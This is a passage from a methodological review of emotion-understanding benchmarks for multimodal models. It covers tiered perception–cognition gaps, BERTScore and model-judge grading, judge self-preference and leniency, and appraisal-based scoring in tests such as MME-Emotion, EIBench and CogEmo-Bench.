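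The table shows the results Wang and colleagues report for six models. In the intent task, the model chooses a suitable aim for a response. Wang and colleagues made InsightNet by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on InsightVQA.

| Model | Perception (accuracy, %) | Understanding (BERTScore F1) | Intent, cognition tier (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.0 | 88.2 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 88.3 | 50.3 |
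| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8 | 89.1 | 56.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.4 | 88.7 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.2 | 87.9 | 41.6 |
| InsightNet | 76.3 | 90.6 | 69.2 |

All 15 models in the full results score between 84 and 91 on understanding, and the 11 general-purpose ones are within 2 points of one another. Training raised InsightNet's score by 18 points on perception and 38 on intent, but by only 2 on understanding. Either the training barely improved the model's explanations, or BERTScore, the metric used to score them, is not sensitive enough to show the improvement.

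Results from EmoBench-M make the second explanation plausible. When Hu and colleagues graded explanations of laughter, Video-LLaMA2.1-AV and GLM-4V-Plus got similar BERTScores of 89.7 and 90.2, but the model judge gave them 40.5 and 74.2. Model judges make mistakes too, but a gap that large is unlikely if the two sets of explanations are almost equal in quality.

The format of the understanding questions is unclear. Wang and colleagues describe them as single-choice, with one correct answer and three wrong ones, but in the results they say they used BERTScore to assess open-ended responses. If models did choose from four options, accuracy would have been the natural measure and would have allowed a direct comparison with perception.

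For the cognition tier's other task, ranking candidate responses, Wang and colleagues compare each model's order with the reference order using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

With four candidates, swapping two neighbours gives a score of 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.8. GPT-4o's ranking score is 77.5, so on average its rankings were about as close to the reference as a ranking with one such swap. This score can't be compared with an accuracy of 77.5% either, because a model that swaps the top two responses has picked the wrong one as best but still scores 0.8. GPT-4o put the right response first 61% of the time.

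Wang and colleagues conclude that existing models are relatively strong at perception but have substantial limitations in understanding and cognition. The understanding scores can't support this, because they are BERTScores, which aren't on the same scale as the accuracies used for perception. The only fair comparison in the table is between the accuracies for perception and intent. The 11 general-purpose models average 54% on perception and 45% on intent, which fits the conclusion. But the gap is mostly a weakness of the smaller models. It is 27 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and almost zero for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 5.5 points higher on intent than on perception.

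The scores are hard to correct for chance because it is unclear how many options each question had. If every perception question had four options, GPT-4o's corrected perception score would be 0.34. If half of them had only two options, positive or negative, it would be 0.21. Its corrected intent score would be 0.34 with four options, or 0.43 with all eight intents the researchers defined. Under any of these assumptions, GPT-4o is no better at perception than at choosing an intent.

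### Scores from a model that can't see

The InsightVQA results include DeepSeek-V3.2, which accepts only text. Wang and colleagues list it among the multimodal models, but they don't describe it with the other models they compared or explain how they ran it. It scored 51.2% on perception, slightly more than GPT-4o, which can process the images.

DeepSeek-V3.2 may have received written descriptions of the images. In that case another model described the images, and the score measures how well DeepSeek-V3.2 can infer an emotion from text. If it received only the questions and options, then a model can get half the perception questions right without any picture, and every other model's perception score becomes doubtful. The score may also have come from a different DeepSeek model that does accept images.

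It is also unclear which model produced the scores listed for Qwen3-Max, because the description and reference that Wang and colleagues give are for Qwen3-VL, a family of vision-language models.

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 87.9 on understanding, in the middle of the range, even though a DeepSeek model wrote the reference answers and BERTScore rewards similar wording.

### How to report a gap

A designer who wants to publish a perception–cognition gap, or a reader who wants to recalculate one, can use this procedure:

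1. Compare like with like. Use questions from both tiers about the same items, with the same inputs, the same answer format and the same number of options. Report written answers and rankings separately. List what each model received, including whether it had images and sound.
2. Correct each task for chance before averaging. State the baseline, and use the share of the most common label if that is higher than blind guessing.
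3. Test people on both tiers, under the same conditions as the models, and report their score for each tier.
4. Give a 95% interval for the gap. Work out the difference item by item if the tiers share their items, and divide the margin by (1 − chance) to put it on the corrected scale.

As on EmoBench-Reddit, asking the same questions several times does not replace the interval. When Hu and colleagues used the majority answer from three or five runs of Gemini 2.0 Flash instead of a single answer, its tier scores changed by less than one point.

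Suppose a test has 400 photographs, each with a four-option question about the emotion and another about its cause. A model gets 82% on emotions and 64% on causes, while people get 94% and 79%.

| | Emotion | Cause | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, accuracy | 82% | 64% | 18 points |
| Model, corrected | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |
| People, corrected | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

The margin treats the two sets of answers as independent, so calculating it item by item would probably make it smaller. The model's gap is clearly real, but the 0.04 difference between it and the smaller gap for people is well within the margin. The designer could report that the model is worse than people at both tasks, by 0.16 on emotions and 0.20 on causes. To claim that the model has a special weakness in explaining emotions, the designer would need more photographs or a larger difference.

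## Grading written explanations

A script can score "What colour is the person's jumper?" by matching the model's answer to the reference answer, because there are few ways to say "blue". This doesn't work for "Why is this person crying?", where "she got into university", "relief after a long wait" and "the letter had good news" are all acceptable. Multiple-choice options would reveal the cause, so a designer who wants the model to work it out needs free-text answers and someone to grade them.

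Grading explanations by hand takes a long time. In *MME-Emotion*, the answers from 20 models contained roughly 490,000 steps. At ten seconds per step, one person would need more than 1,300 hours to grade them. Formulas such as BERTScore take little compute, but their scores barely change when the reason is wrong. Designers therefore tend to use a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, in the higher tiers and keep exact scoring in the lower ones. With this split, a stricter judge makes the perception–cognition gap look larger.

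### How MME-Emotion marks an answer

MME-Emotion has 6,500 video clips, which its designers took from the test portions of public datasets. Its eight tasks cover emotion, sentiment and intent. The prompt lists the possible labels and tells the model to think step by step. Three other models then process each answer:

1. GPT-4.1 splits the answer into short steps and puts the predicted emotion in the last one. It receives only the answer, so the clip can't influence the split.
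2. Qwen2-Audio describes the voice in the clip.
3. GPT-4o receives frames from the clip, the description of the voice, the true label and the steps. It marks each step right or wrong.

The marks give three scores:

recognition score = share of clips on which the last step matches the true label

reasoning score = average share of the other steps that GPT-4o marks right

combined score = α × recognition + (1 − α) × reasoning, with α = 0.5

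If a clip has several true emotions, the recognition score is the share of them that the model names, with no penalty for also naming wrong ones. A model that listed every label would score 100%. This may be why Video-LLaVA, a small open model, beats Gemini 2.5 Pro on the multi-emotion task by 52.7 to 50.6, although its overall recognition score is only 25.8.

Suppose a clip shows the person with the acceptance letter, and the true label is "joy". Model A writes that the person has tears on their cheeks, a sheet of paper in their hand and a shaking voice, and that the emotion is sadness. It scores 0 for recognition and 100 for reasoning. Model B writes only "joy" and scores 100 for recognition and 0 for reasoning. Both have a combined score of 50.

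### Good reasons for the wrong emotion

The table shows the four models with the highest combined scores, the two with the lowest, and the average of all 20.

| Model | Steps per answer | Recognition | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 39.3 | 72.7 | 56.0 |
| Audio-Reasoner | 5.0 | 38.1 | 71.6 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.4 | 27.8 | 79.8 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 4.8 | 31.3 | 75.7 | 53.5 |
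| HumanOmni | 1.0 | 36.0 | 0.3 | 18.1 |
| Emotion-LLaMA | 1.0 | 25.1 | 0.4 | 12.8 |
| Average of 20 models | 3.8 | 29.4 | 49.5 | 39.5 |

Sixteen of the 20 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, score higher on reasoning than on recognition. This result seems to contradict the claim that models recognise emotions well and explain them poorly.

The contradiction is weaker than it looks, because many of the "reasoning" steps describe a face, a posture or a tone of voice. EmoBench-Reddit would put a description of tears in the perception tier and naming the emotion in the cognition tier. Gemini's results would then fit the usual claim that it describes clips better than it interprets them.

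The marking rule also favours reasoning. Under the prompt, GPT-4o should fail a reasoning step only if it clearly contradicts the frames or the sound, so a vague step almost always passes. The instructions to GPT-4.1 may produce vague steps. Their sample answer mentions a man's green shirt and furrowed brows, but the sample split begins with "Observe the setting and characters in the video", which makes no claim that the clip could contradict.

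The description of the voice also depends on the emotion label, so it is not independent evidence. The prompt gives Qwen2-Audio the label as the true emotion and asks which features of the voice reflect it. For the crying person, it would have to look for signs of joy in the sobs. If the label is wrong, the description will probably support it anyway, and GPT-4o may then mark as wrong a step that describes the voice correctly.

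A model may therefore score high on reasoning but answer wrongly because it noticed the right cues and drew the wrong conclusion, or because its steps were too vague to be marked wrong. The label may also be doubtful or hard to distinguish from similar ones. On the fine-grained sentiment task, which has nine categories, GPT-4o scores 79.7 for reasoning but 7.6 for recognition, below the 11 expected from guessing.

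More specific marks would help separate these cases. In *Face Is Not All You Need* (2026), a model judge gives separate scores for the cues a model noticed, the inference it drew from them, and whether its reasoning agrees with its final label. A designer can also check agreement by having someone read the explanation without the label and name the emotion. In *Emotion-Coherent Reasoning for Multimodal LLMs via Emotional Rationale Verifier* (2025), people who did this chose the same emotion as GPT-4.1-mini 92.9% of the time, so a model can probably do this part of the grading.

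### Answers without reasons

HumanOmni has the fourth-highest recognition score of the 20 models but the second-lowest combined score. It nearly always answers with just a label, and the test gives zero for reasoning when there are no steps to mark. Its reasoning score of 0.3 therefore reflects missing explanations rather than bad reasoning.

Across the 20 models, the average number of steps correlates at 0.92 with the reasoning score and −0.01 with the recognition score. Most of the link with reasoning comes from whether a model explains itself at all. Among the 12 models that average more than four steps, the correlation with the reasoning score falls to 0.29. *MME-Emotion* notes that models with more steps perform better overall and recommends encouraging deeper reasoning, but in the published averages, models with more steps do not tend to recognise emotions better.

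In *MER-R1*, Han, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by having the same model answer with and without reasoning first. Across nine recognition datasets, their baseline model averaged 71.1 when it answered directly and 70.5 when it reasoned first. Direct answers named more of the true emotions, while answers after reasoning included fewer false ones.

Some model judges also favor length itself. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Llama and two other judges preferred padded answers, Claude preferred the shorter versions, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports very little length bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, a test of chat answers, but warns against assuming the same for other tasks. The advantage of longer answers in MME-Emotion therefore probably comes more from the scoring rule than from GPT-4o's preferences.

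Splitting an answer into steps can also make a very short answer look like reasoning. On the fine-grained sentiment task, Video-LLaVA's answers average 14 tokens, or roughly ten words, yet GPT-4.1 splits them into three steps on average. GPT-4o scores their reasoning at 73.6, although Video-LLaVA names the right sentiment only 5.8% of the time. A test designer can make such scores easier to interpret by reporting how many answers contain no reasons, scoring reasoning only on the rest, and marking as failed any step that makes no claim about the clip.

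### When the judge marks its own answers

GPT-4o is both the judge and one of the tested models. It has the highest reasoning score, 79.8, but ranks only 14th for recognition. This gap may mean that GPT-4o favors its own answers or that it describes clips well. To separate bias from quality, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted grade from the grade a judge gives its own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses human scores for the same purpose.

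If experts scored GPT-4o's steps 75 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 71, GPT-4o's grades would be 4.8 points too high for its own steps and 1.7 points too high for Gemini's. That would suggest about 3 points of self-preference.

Recent studies disagree about how common self-preference is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions, and all favoured their own. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. But Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference when judges graded selections without knowing who had made them. Scores rose when the researchers labelled a selection as the judge's own and fell when they labelled it as another's, whether or not the label was true. Selections also show less of a model's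 writing style than full answers do.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) is the study closest to MME-Emotion's format. Its judge models decided whether an answer met each criterion on a list. Even when a program could check the criteria, some judges were more than 50% more likely to mark a failed criterion as met if the answer was their own. On subjective medical criteria, self-preference changed scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

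In MME-Emotion, the judge's prompt doesn't name the model that wrote the answer, and GPT-4.1's rewriting removes some of the answer's style. But if GPT-4o mistakes a grimace for a smile when it answers, it may make the same mistake when it judges, and then it will mark its own wrong step as correct. This would raise its score even if it didn't prefer its own work. Other OpenAI models wouldn't necessarily benefit, and GPT-4.1 scores only 65.2 for reasoning.

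The researchers checked GPT-4o's grading by having five experts mark 373 steps from 100 randomly chosen questions. The rank correlation between the experts' scores and GPT-4o's was 0.95, and Cohen's kappa was 0.86. These figures rule out the possibility that GPT-4o marks nearly at random, and suggest that experts who followed the same rules would give similar average scores.

The correlation and kappa can't both describe single right-or-wrong marks, because on such marks they would be almost equal. The correlation probably uses totals for each answer, where opposite errors cancel out, so kappa is the better guide to individual marks.

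Even kappa may slightly overstate GPT-4o's agreement with the experts. The sample has 3.7 steps per question, about the same as the average for whole answers including the predicted emotion. About 100 of the 373 marks therefore probably only compare that emotion with the true label, which is easy. If GPT-4o and the experts agreed on all of these, and about two thirds of the other steps were right, kappa for the other steps would be about 0.8, which is still good agreement.

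The check can't rule out self-preference by the judge, GPT-4o, because a sample of 100 answers from 20 models would contain only about five of its own. The check also can't show that the marking rule is sensible, because experts who apply a lenient rule will pass the same vague steps as the judge.

### Changing the judge

By 2026 Han and colleagues no longer had access to GPT-4o, so they used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge for all the models they compared. The table shows their results beside the original ones.

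| Model | Judge | Recognition | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion-LLaMA | GPT-4o | 25.1 | 0.4 | 12.8 |
| Emotion-LLaMA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 21.1 | 42.4 | 31.8 |
| AffectGPT | GPT-4o | 11.9 | 50.6 | 31.2 |
| AffectGPT | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 19.7 | 57.4 | 38.6 |
| Baseline of Han and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 27.9 | 62.7 | 45.3 |
| VideoAuto-R1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.5 | 58.8 | 46.6 |
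| MER-R1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.4 | 64.6 | 51.5 |

Emotion-LLaMA's reasoning score rises from 0.4 in the original study to 42.4 in Han and colleagues' results. Switching judges can't explain this alone, since an answer with only a label has no reasoning steps to pass. AffectGPT's recognition score also rises by 8 points, although comparing two labels leaves little room for judgement. Han and colleagues probably ran the models differently too, perhaps with another prompt, so MER-R1's combined score of 51.5 doesn't show that it is worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 56.0 in the original study.

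Comparisons within the new results are safer. Han and colleagues trained MER-R1 with one reward for naming the true emotions and another for avoiding false ones. MER-R1 beats their baseline by 10.5 points on recognition but by only 1.9 on reasoning. VideoAuto-R1 beats the baseline by 6.6 points on recognition but scores 3.9 points lower on reasoning. A model can evidently improve at recognition without scoring much better on reasoning.

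Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OmniOPSD*, report a similar pattern. Their model scores 42.4 for recognition, higher than any of the 20 models in the original study. Its combined score of 51.4 implies about 60 for reasoning. They started from Qwen2.5-Omni, which scored 17.4 for recognition and 59.3 for reasoning in that study. If the two sets of scores are comparable, nearly all the improvement is in recognition.

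Scores can also change when a newer model from the same company replaces the judge. *Emotion-LLaMAv2 and MMEVerse* (2026) reports that its explanation scores differ from those in earlier work because GPT-4o replaced GPT-3.5 as the judge, and warns that the results are valid only if the same version is used throughout. A judge with downloadable weights avoids this problem because later researchers can run exactly the same model.

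### A pass mark for descriptions

EmoBench-Reddit reverses the usual pattern, because its only free-text question, the picture description, is in the perception tier. Li and colleagues grade the description in two ways and combine the results.

An embedding model first turns the description and the reference into lists of numbers, x and y, that represent their meaning. Their cosine similarity is close to 1 when the two texts have similar meanings:

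similarity = (x · y) / (|x| × |y|)

Claude 4 then scores how well the description matches the reference on a scale from 0 to 1. The final grade is a weighted average:

grade = w × similarity + (1 − w) × Claude's score

A description passes if its grade is above 0.75, and a model's score on the question is the share of its descriptions that pass. Li and colleagues don't give the value of w, which can determine the result.

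Suppose the reference is "A person with tears on their cheeks holds a sheet of paper". One model writes "Someone is crying, with a letter in one hand", which is accurate but uses different words. Another writes "A person with freckles on their cheeks holds a sheet of paper", which nearly matches the reference's wording but misses the tears. The scores in the table are invented.

| Description | Similarity | Claude's score | Grade, w = 0.3 | Grade, w = 0.5 | Grade, w = 0.7 |
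|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crying, with a letter | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.83, pass | 0.78, pass | 0.73, fail |
| Freckles, with a sheet of paper | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.70, fail | 0.76, pass | 0.82, pass |

With a low weight on similarity, only the accurate description passes. With a high weight, only the wrong one does.

The pass mark can also make a model's score sensitive to small changes in the judge's strictness. If a model's grades follow a bell curve with an average of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.08, about 69% of its descriptions pass, close to GPT-5's actual 68%. If a stricter judge lowered every grade by 0.04, only 50% would pass. Publishing the average grade along with the pass rate would show how far a model was from the pass mark.

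Claude 4 also drafted the reference descriptions, which at least two people then revised. None of the nine tested models is a Claude model, so Claude never grades its own answers, but its drafts influence which details earn credit. For example, if a draft includes the curtains in a scene but omits a letter, and the reviewers don't notice, a model that mentions the letter gets no credit for it. Li and colleagues say they want to rely less on model judges in future.

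### Plausible explanations and subjective questions

A model judge can also accept a wrong answer because the explanation sounds reasonable. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 judges questions about pictures, each with a right or wrong answer. The judges had no reference answer, so they had to check the picture. They saw the answer either alone or with the reasoning that had produced it.

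| | Answer alone | With its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that judges rejected | 42.4% | 28.6% |
| Right answers that judges rejected | 23.3% | 11.7% |

The reasoning made judges more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. The resulting gains and losses in accuracy largely cancelled out, so overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, and a designer who looked only at that figure would miss the change.

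Let t be the true share of right answers, a the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then:

score = a × t + b × (1 − t)

With the averages above, a model that answers half the questions correctly would score 67% if it gave only answers and 80% if it added its reasoning. A model that answers 80% correctly would score 85% with reasoning, only 5 points more than the first model, although its true accuracy is 30 points higher.

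These figures may be too pessimistic for emotion tests, because the questions were hard and the judges could answer only about half of them on their own. In MME-Emotion, GPT-4o also receives the true label, which protects the recognition score, but it has no reference for the reasoning steps. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the judge that Han and colleagues used, was among the 14 judges. It rejected 41% of wrong answers when they came without reasoning and 28% when they came with it.

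Rich detail can have a similar effect. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that judges favour the more informative of two answers even when the picture contradicts it. When the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of the pairs, the judges chose correctly more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, the judges did only slightly better than guessing.

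A language model that grades answers well on one criterion may grade the same answers badly on a more subjective one. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five model judges and three people graded the same answers to questions about culture. On task quality, the judges agreed with the people 88% as much as the people agreed with each other. On two criteria that were more subjective, that figure fell to 58% and 66%.

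However, higher-level questions don't always produce lower agreement. *MMDS-Bench* (2026), a test about the positions people take on social media, compares human and model grades for different parts of an answer. The correlations ranged from 0.47 to 0.78 for understanding individual messages, but from 0.84 to 0.93 for how the positions relate to each other. Designers have to measure agreement for each tier because they can't predict it from the tier's name.

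How they treat disagreement among people matters too. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that comparing a judge with people's pooled labels often makes it seem as good as a person, or better, when the people disagree. One reason is that an average is less noisy than a single opinion. If people's grades correlate at r with one another, the expected correlation between one more person and the average of k people is:

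r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × r)

If two people's scores correlate at r = 0.5, one more person's scores should correlate at 0.61 with the average of three people's. A judge that reaches 0.61 against that average is therefore only about as good as one more person, even though 0.61 is higher than the 0.5 between people.

### Validating a judge on each tier

A designer can use this checklist for every tier that has written answers:

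1. **Take a separate sample from each tier.** Include every tested model. If agreement is around 90%, about 140 answers per tier give a margin of 5 points. Count answers, not steps, because the steps in one answer are related.
2. **Have at least three people grade each answer.** They should see the same material as the judge, but not its marks or the names of the models. Compare the judge with each person separately, and report the answers on which people disagree as their own group.
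3. **Report a and b as well as agreement.** A single figure can mislead. For one dialogue system in *ES-MemEval* (2026), a test of emotional support, the judge and the people gave the same grade 86.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.19 because nearly all the grades were high.
4. **Plant mistakes.** Change a smile to a frown in an explanation, or replace it with one for another clip. The judge should fail both. Then add empty sentences to a good explanation, which shouldn't raise its grade. Finally, remove the pictures. If the marks hardly change, the judge is relying on the text.
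5. **Check the judge's own answers.** Have people grade extra answers by the judge and its relatives, and compare the errors with those for other models. A second judge from another company is useful, but not a substitute for the people.
6. **Keep the judge fixed.** Publish its exact version, the prompt, any weights and pass marks, and every grade. If the judge has to change, grade all the old answers again.
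7. **Correct the score before calculating a gap.** Rearranging the formula for a judge's score gives t = (score − b) / (a − b). Suppose a model scores 85% on perception with exact scoring and 75% on cognition with a judge. If the judge accepts 95% of right explanations and 35% of wrong ones, the corrected cognition score is (0.75 − 0.35) / (0.95 − 0.35), or 67%. The gap is then 18 points instead of 10.

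## Testing whether models can say why an emotion arises

Most tiered tests contain only a few questions about causes. HitEmotion's top tier, for example, mixes them with questions about sarcasm and laughter. EIBench and CogEmo-Bench focus on causes, and AICA-Bench has a separate task for them, so these three provide better evidence of whether a model that can name an emotion can also explain it.

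### EIBench: listing the triggers

In *Why We Feel*, Lin, Sun and colleagues call their task emotion interpretation. The evaluator shows the model an image, states the emotion and asks what might have caused it, so the model can't fail by naming the wrong emotion. The model then lists triggers, which may be visible, such as a long queue, or implied, such as bad news from home.

EIBench has 1,615 basic samples, each about one emotion (anger, sadness, excitement or happiness), and 50 complex samples, each with one image and questions about several emotions. In one complex sample, the image shows a woman helping a girl with a craft task, and the questions ask why the girl is upset, why she is happy and why the woman is angry.

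Lin and colleagues produced the reference triggers by repeated self-questioning:

1. GPT-4 works out whom the question is about and what the user wants to know, and the vision-language model LLaVA-NEXT-34B describes that person.
2. LLaVA answers four general questions about the image: how many people there are, what they are doing, what their faces show and what their body language suggests.
3. LLaVA then asks and answers questions about the particular scene.
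4. A language model condenses the answers into a list of triggers.
5. Four people delete invented triggers, remove irrelevant ones and add background knowledge.

A model judge, either LLaMA-3 or ChatGPT, then checks which reference triggers appear in the tested model's answer. The score is recall, the share of reference triggers that the tested model mentions. Extra triggers don't lower the score, so a model can improve its score by listing many guesses.

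Some of the reference triggers are signs of the emotion rather than causes, because the researchers count facial expressions and posture as possible triggers. For a woman looking out of a car window with delight, the list includes the snowy scene and "smile on her face". For the upset girl, it includes "crying". Expressions and body movements make up 23% of the triggers in the basic samples and 36% in the complex ones. A few of the movements, such as the effort of climbing a steep slope, may be real causes, but a model that lists only causes will still lose marks.

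Other triggers are guesses. The five listed for a contented woman include both "positive news about her health" and "good news about her health", so a model that makes this one guess could get credit for two triggers. A model that suggests her pain has eased gets none, although that may fit the picture just as well.

### What the four settings change

Lin and colleagues tested models in four settings. The table shows the results for LLaVA-NEXT-34B on the basic samples.

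| Setting | LLaMA-3 as judge | ChatGPT as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 49.0 | 47.1 |
| Question and a caption | 56.6 | 56.2 |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 53.8 | 50.5 |
| Repeated self-questioning | 68.8 | 68.0 |

The last setting repeats the procedure that produced the first draft of the references, with the same vision-language model. The 20-point gain therefore partly reflects how much of that draft the human editors kept, so it can't all be credited to careful questioning.

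Step-by-step prompting did not consistently help the eight open models, although the researchers say that it generally helps. It raised the scores of four models and lowered those of the other four when LLaMA-3 was the judge, and raised two and lowered six when ChatGPT was the judge.

Captions helped most models, and a caption can provide much of the information a model would otherwise get from the image. LLaMA-3, which can't process images, scored 44.7 with the caption alone, while GPT-4V scored 46.9 with the image and no caption. LLaMA-3 was also the judge for both scores. With ChatGPT as judge, the gap was larger, with LLaMA-3 at 41.9 and GPT-4V at 48.6.

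The role assigned in the prompt matters even more. Claude 3 Haiku scored 63.2 when told to act as an expert on emotion, 58.3 with no role, and 31.8 when told to act as an expert on architecture. The role didn't change what the model had learned about why people get angry, so a low score can simply mean that the model was responding to a different task.

### Basic and complex cases

All the tested models were available by early 2025. The table gives their recall on the question alone, with LLaMA-3 as judge.

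| Model | Basic | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63.2 | 24.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 54.4 | 38.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54.1 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4o | 50.0 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4V | 46.9 | 28.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 26.5 | 22.0 |

Every model scores lower on the complex samples than on the basic ones, and the model that scores highest on the basic samples drops by 39 points. With only 50 samples, the 95% margin of error for a score near 39% could be as wide as 14 points. That is too small to explain the drop, but GPT-4o's lead over LLaVA-1.5 could be due to chance.

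Lin and colleagues plausibly attribute the fall to the difficulty of handling several perspectives and overlapping emotions. But the reference answers also change. More of the complex triggers are expressions and movements, such as "head turning back" for an excited child, so a model that answers with causes can miss more of them. EIBench has no human scores to distinguish the two explanations.

### One event, two emotions

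A list of triggers also leaves out why they mattered to the person. Appraisal theory, which many psychologists accept in some form, holds that an event produces an emotion through the person's evaluation of what it means for them. *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a poor exam result. A student who takes it as proof of personal failure feels sad, while one who sees a chance to improve feels determined, so an answer that names only the exam result doesn't explain either emotion.

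The table fills in the example with invented details, using the six dimensions of appraisal in CogEmo-Bench.

| Dimension | What it covers | Sad student | Determined student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal congruence | Whether the event helps or hinders the person's goals | The degree is out of reach | The degree will take more work |
| Coping potential | Whether the person can deal with the event | Nothing will help | A better study plan will help |
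| Accountability | Who or what is responsible | Lack of talent | Lack of preparation |
| Future expectancy | What the person expects to happen | Another failure | A better result next time |
| Arousal | How active the body and behaviour are | Low | High |
| Action tendency | What the person is inclined to do | Withdraw | Start revising |

The first four dimensions are evaluations of the event. Arousal and action tendency describe the reaction to it, and a viewer can often judge arousal from a voice or a face without knowing what happened.

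*Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (Yeo and Jaidka, 2025), a text-only study, found that every model tested could link emotions to whether an event furthered someone's goals. The models were much less reliable on appraisals of accountability, which help distinguish anger at someone else from guilt.

### CogEmo-Bench: scoring appraisals

CogEmo-Bench, by Li and colleagues (not the EmoBench-Reddit team), applies appraisal theory to video. It uses 1,008 clips set aside from the MER2025 dataset. Each clip has one of eight emotion labels and a reference appraisal on each of the six dimensions.

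One model, Qwen3-Omni, described the scene, face, voice and words without naming emotions. A second model, GPT-5.4, turned the description into a paragraph that covered all six appraisal dimensions and ended in an emotion label. Trained volunteers then compared the results with the clips. Under the rule for the whole collection, a paragraph could stay unchanged if a volunteer accepted the emotion and at least four of the six appraisals, so a "human-verified" paragraph may contain up to two appraisals that the volunteer didn't accept.

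In the test, a general-purpose model receives the transcript and any pictures or sound it can process, and must name the emotion and "explain why the person may feel this way". Another language model sorts the explanation into the six dimensions, leaving empty any that the explanation doesn't cover. Li and colleagues then measure the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each appraisal and its reference, as in the grading of EmoBench-Reddit's descriptions. An appraisal missing from the tested model's explanation gets a similarity of 0.

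appraisal score = 100 × average of the six dimension scores

where each dimension score is the average similarity over the clips. The table shows results for selected models, including several from July and August 2026. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the eight emotions, so rare emotions count as much as common ones. CogEmo-MoE is the researchers' own model.

| Model | Input besides the transcript | Emotion accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 | Appraisal score |
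|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoChat-Flash | Pictures | 55.4 | 39.1 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | Pictures | 46.3 | 36.9 | 56.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Pictures | 51.6 | 43.5 | 48.3 |
| Grok-4.3 | Pictures | 46.8 | 39.8 | 45.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | Pictures | 46.1 | 39.0 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Pictures | 57.0 | 46.3 | 49.5 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | Pictures and sound | 59.1 | 46.0 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Pictures and sound | 63.1 | 52.2 | 46.1 |
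| CogEmo-MoE | Pictures and sound | 71.4 | 57.2 | 70.6 |

A model appears able to do relatively well at either recognising emotions or explaining them while doing poorly at the other. VideoChat-Flash names the right emotion more often than GPT-5.2, but its appraisal score is near zero. GPT-5.2 has the highest appraisal score of the 19 existing models but gets most of the emotions wrong. Li and colleagues conclude that recognising an emotion does not imply understanding why it arises.

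Part of the difference in recognition comes from neutral clips, which make up 43.8% of the test. A program that always answered "neutral" would trail GPT-5.2 by less than 3 points in accuracy. VideoChat-Flash leads GPT-5.2 by 9 points in accuracy but only 2 in macro-F1, so the two models perform about equally well when every emotion has the same weight. GPT-5.2 may lose accuracy by finding emotion in clips labelled neutral. In one published case, a woman apologises politely for disturbing someone and explains that a man has offended a noble. GPT-5.2 calls her anxious, but the label is "neutral".

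Across all 19 existing models, emotion accuracy and the appraisal score have a correlation of 0.46, which rises to 0.68 without VideoChat-Flash. The two abilities are therefore more closely related across models than the most striking pair suggests.

### Silence counts as inability

The instructions for a reference paragraph require all six dimensions, but those for general-purpose models don't mention any. Since every gap in an answer scores 0, the score for a dimension is roughly:

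dimension score = share of answers that mention it × average similarity when they do

A model that mentions a dimension in every answer with a similarity of 0.5 scores 50, while one that mentions it in half its answers with a similarity of 0.9 scores only 45, even though its appraisals are much closer to the references.

| Model | Goal congruence | Coping | Accountability | Future | Arousal | Action tendency |
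|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoChat-Flash | 6.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 53.4 | 48.4 | 70.3 | 53.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 53.6 | 46.5 | 41.2 | 39.2 | 70.4 | 38.8 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 40.8 | 26.4 | 30.4 | 24.4 | 72.3 | 23.5 |
| CogEmo-MoE | 59.8 | 77.8 | 67.8 | 65.3 | 81.3 | 71.7 |

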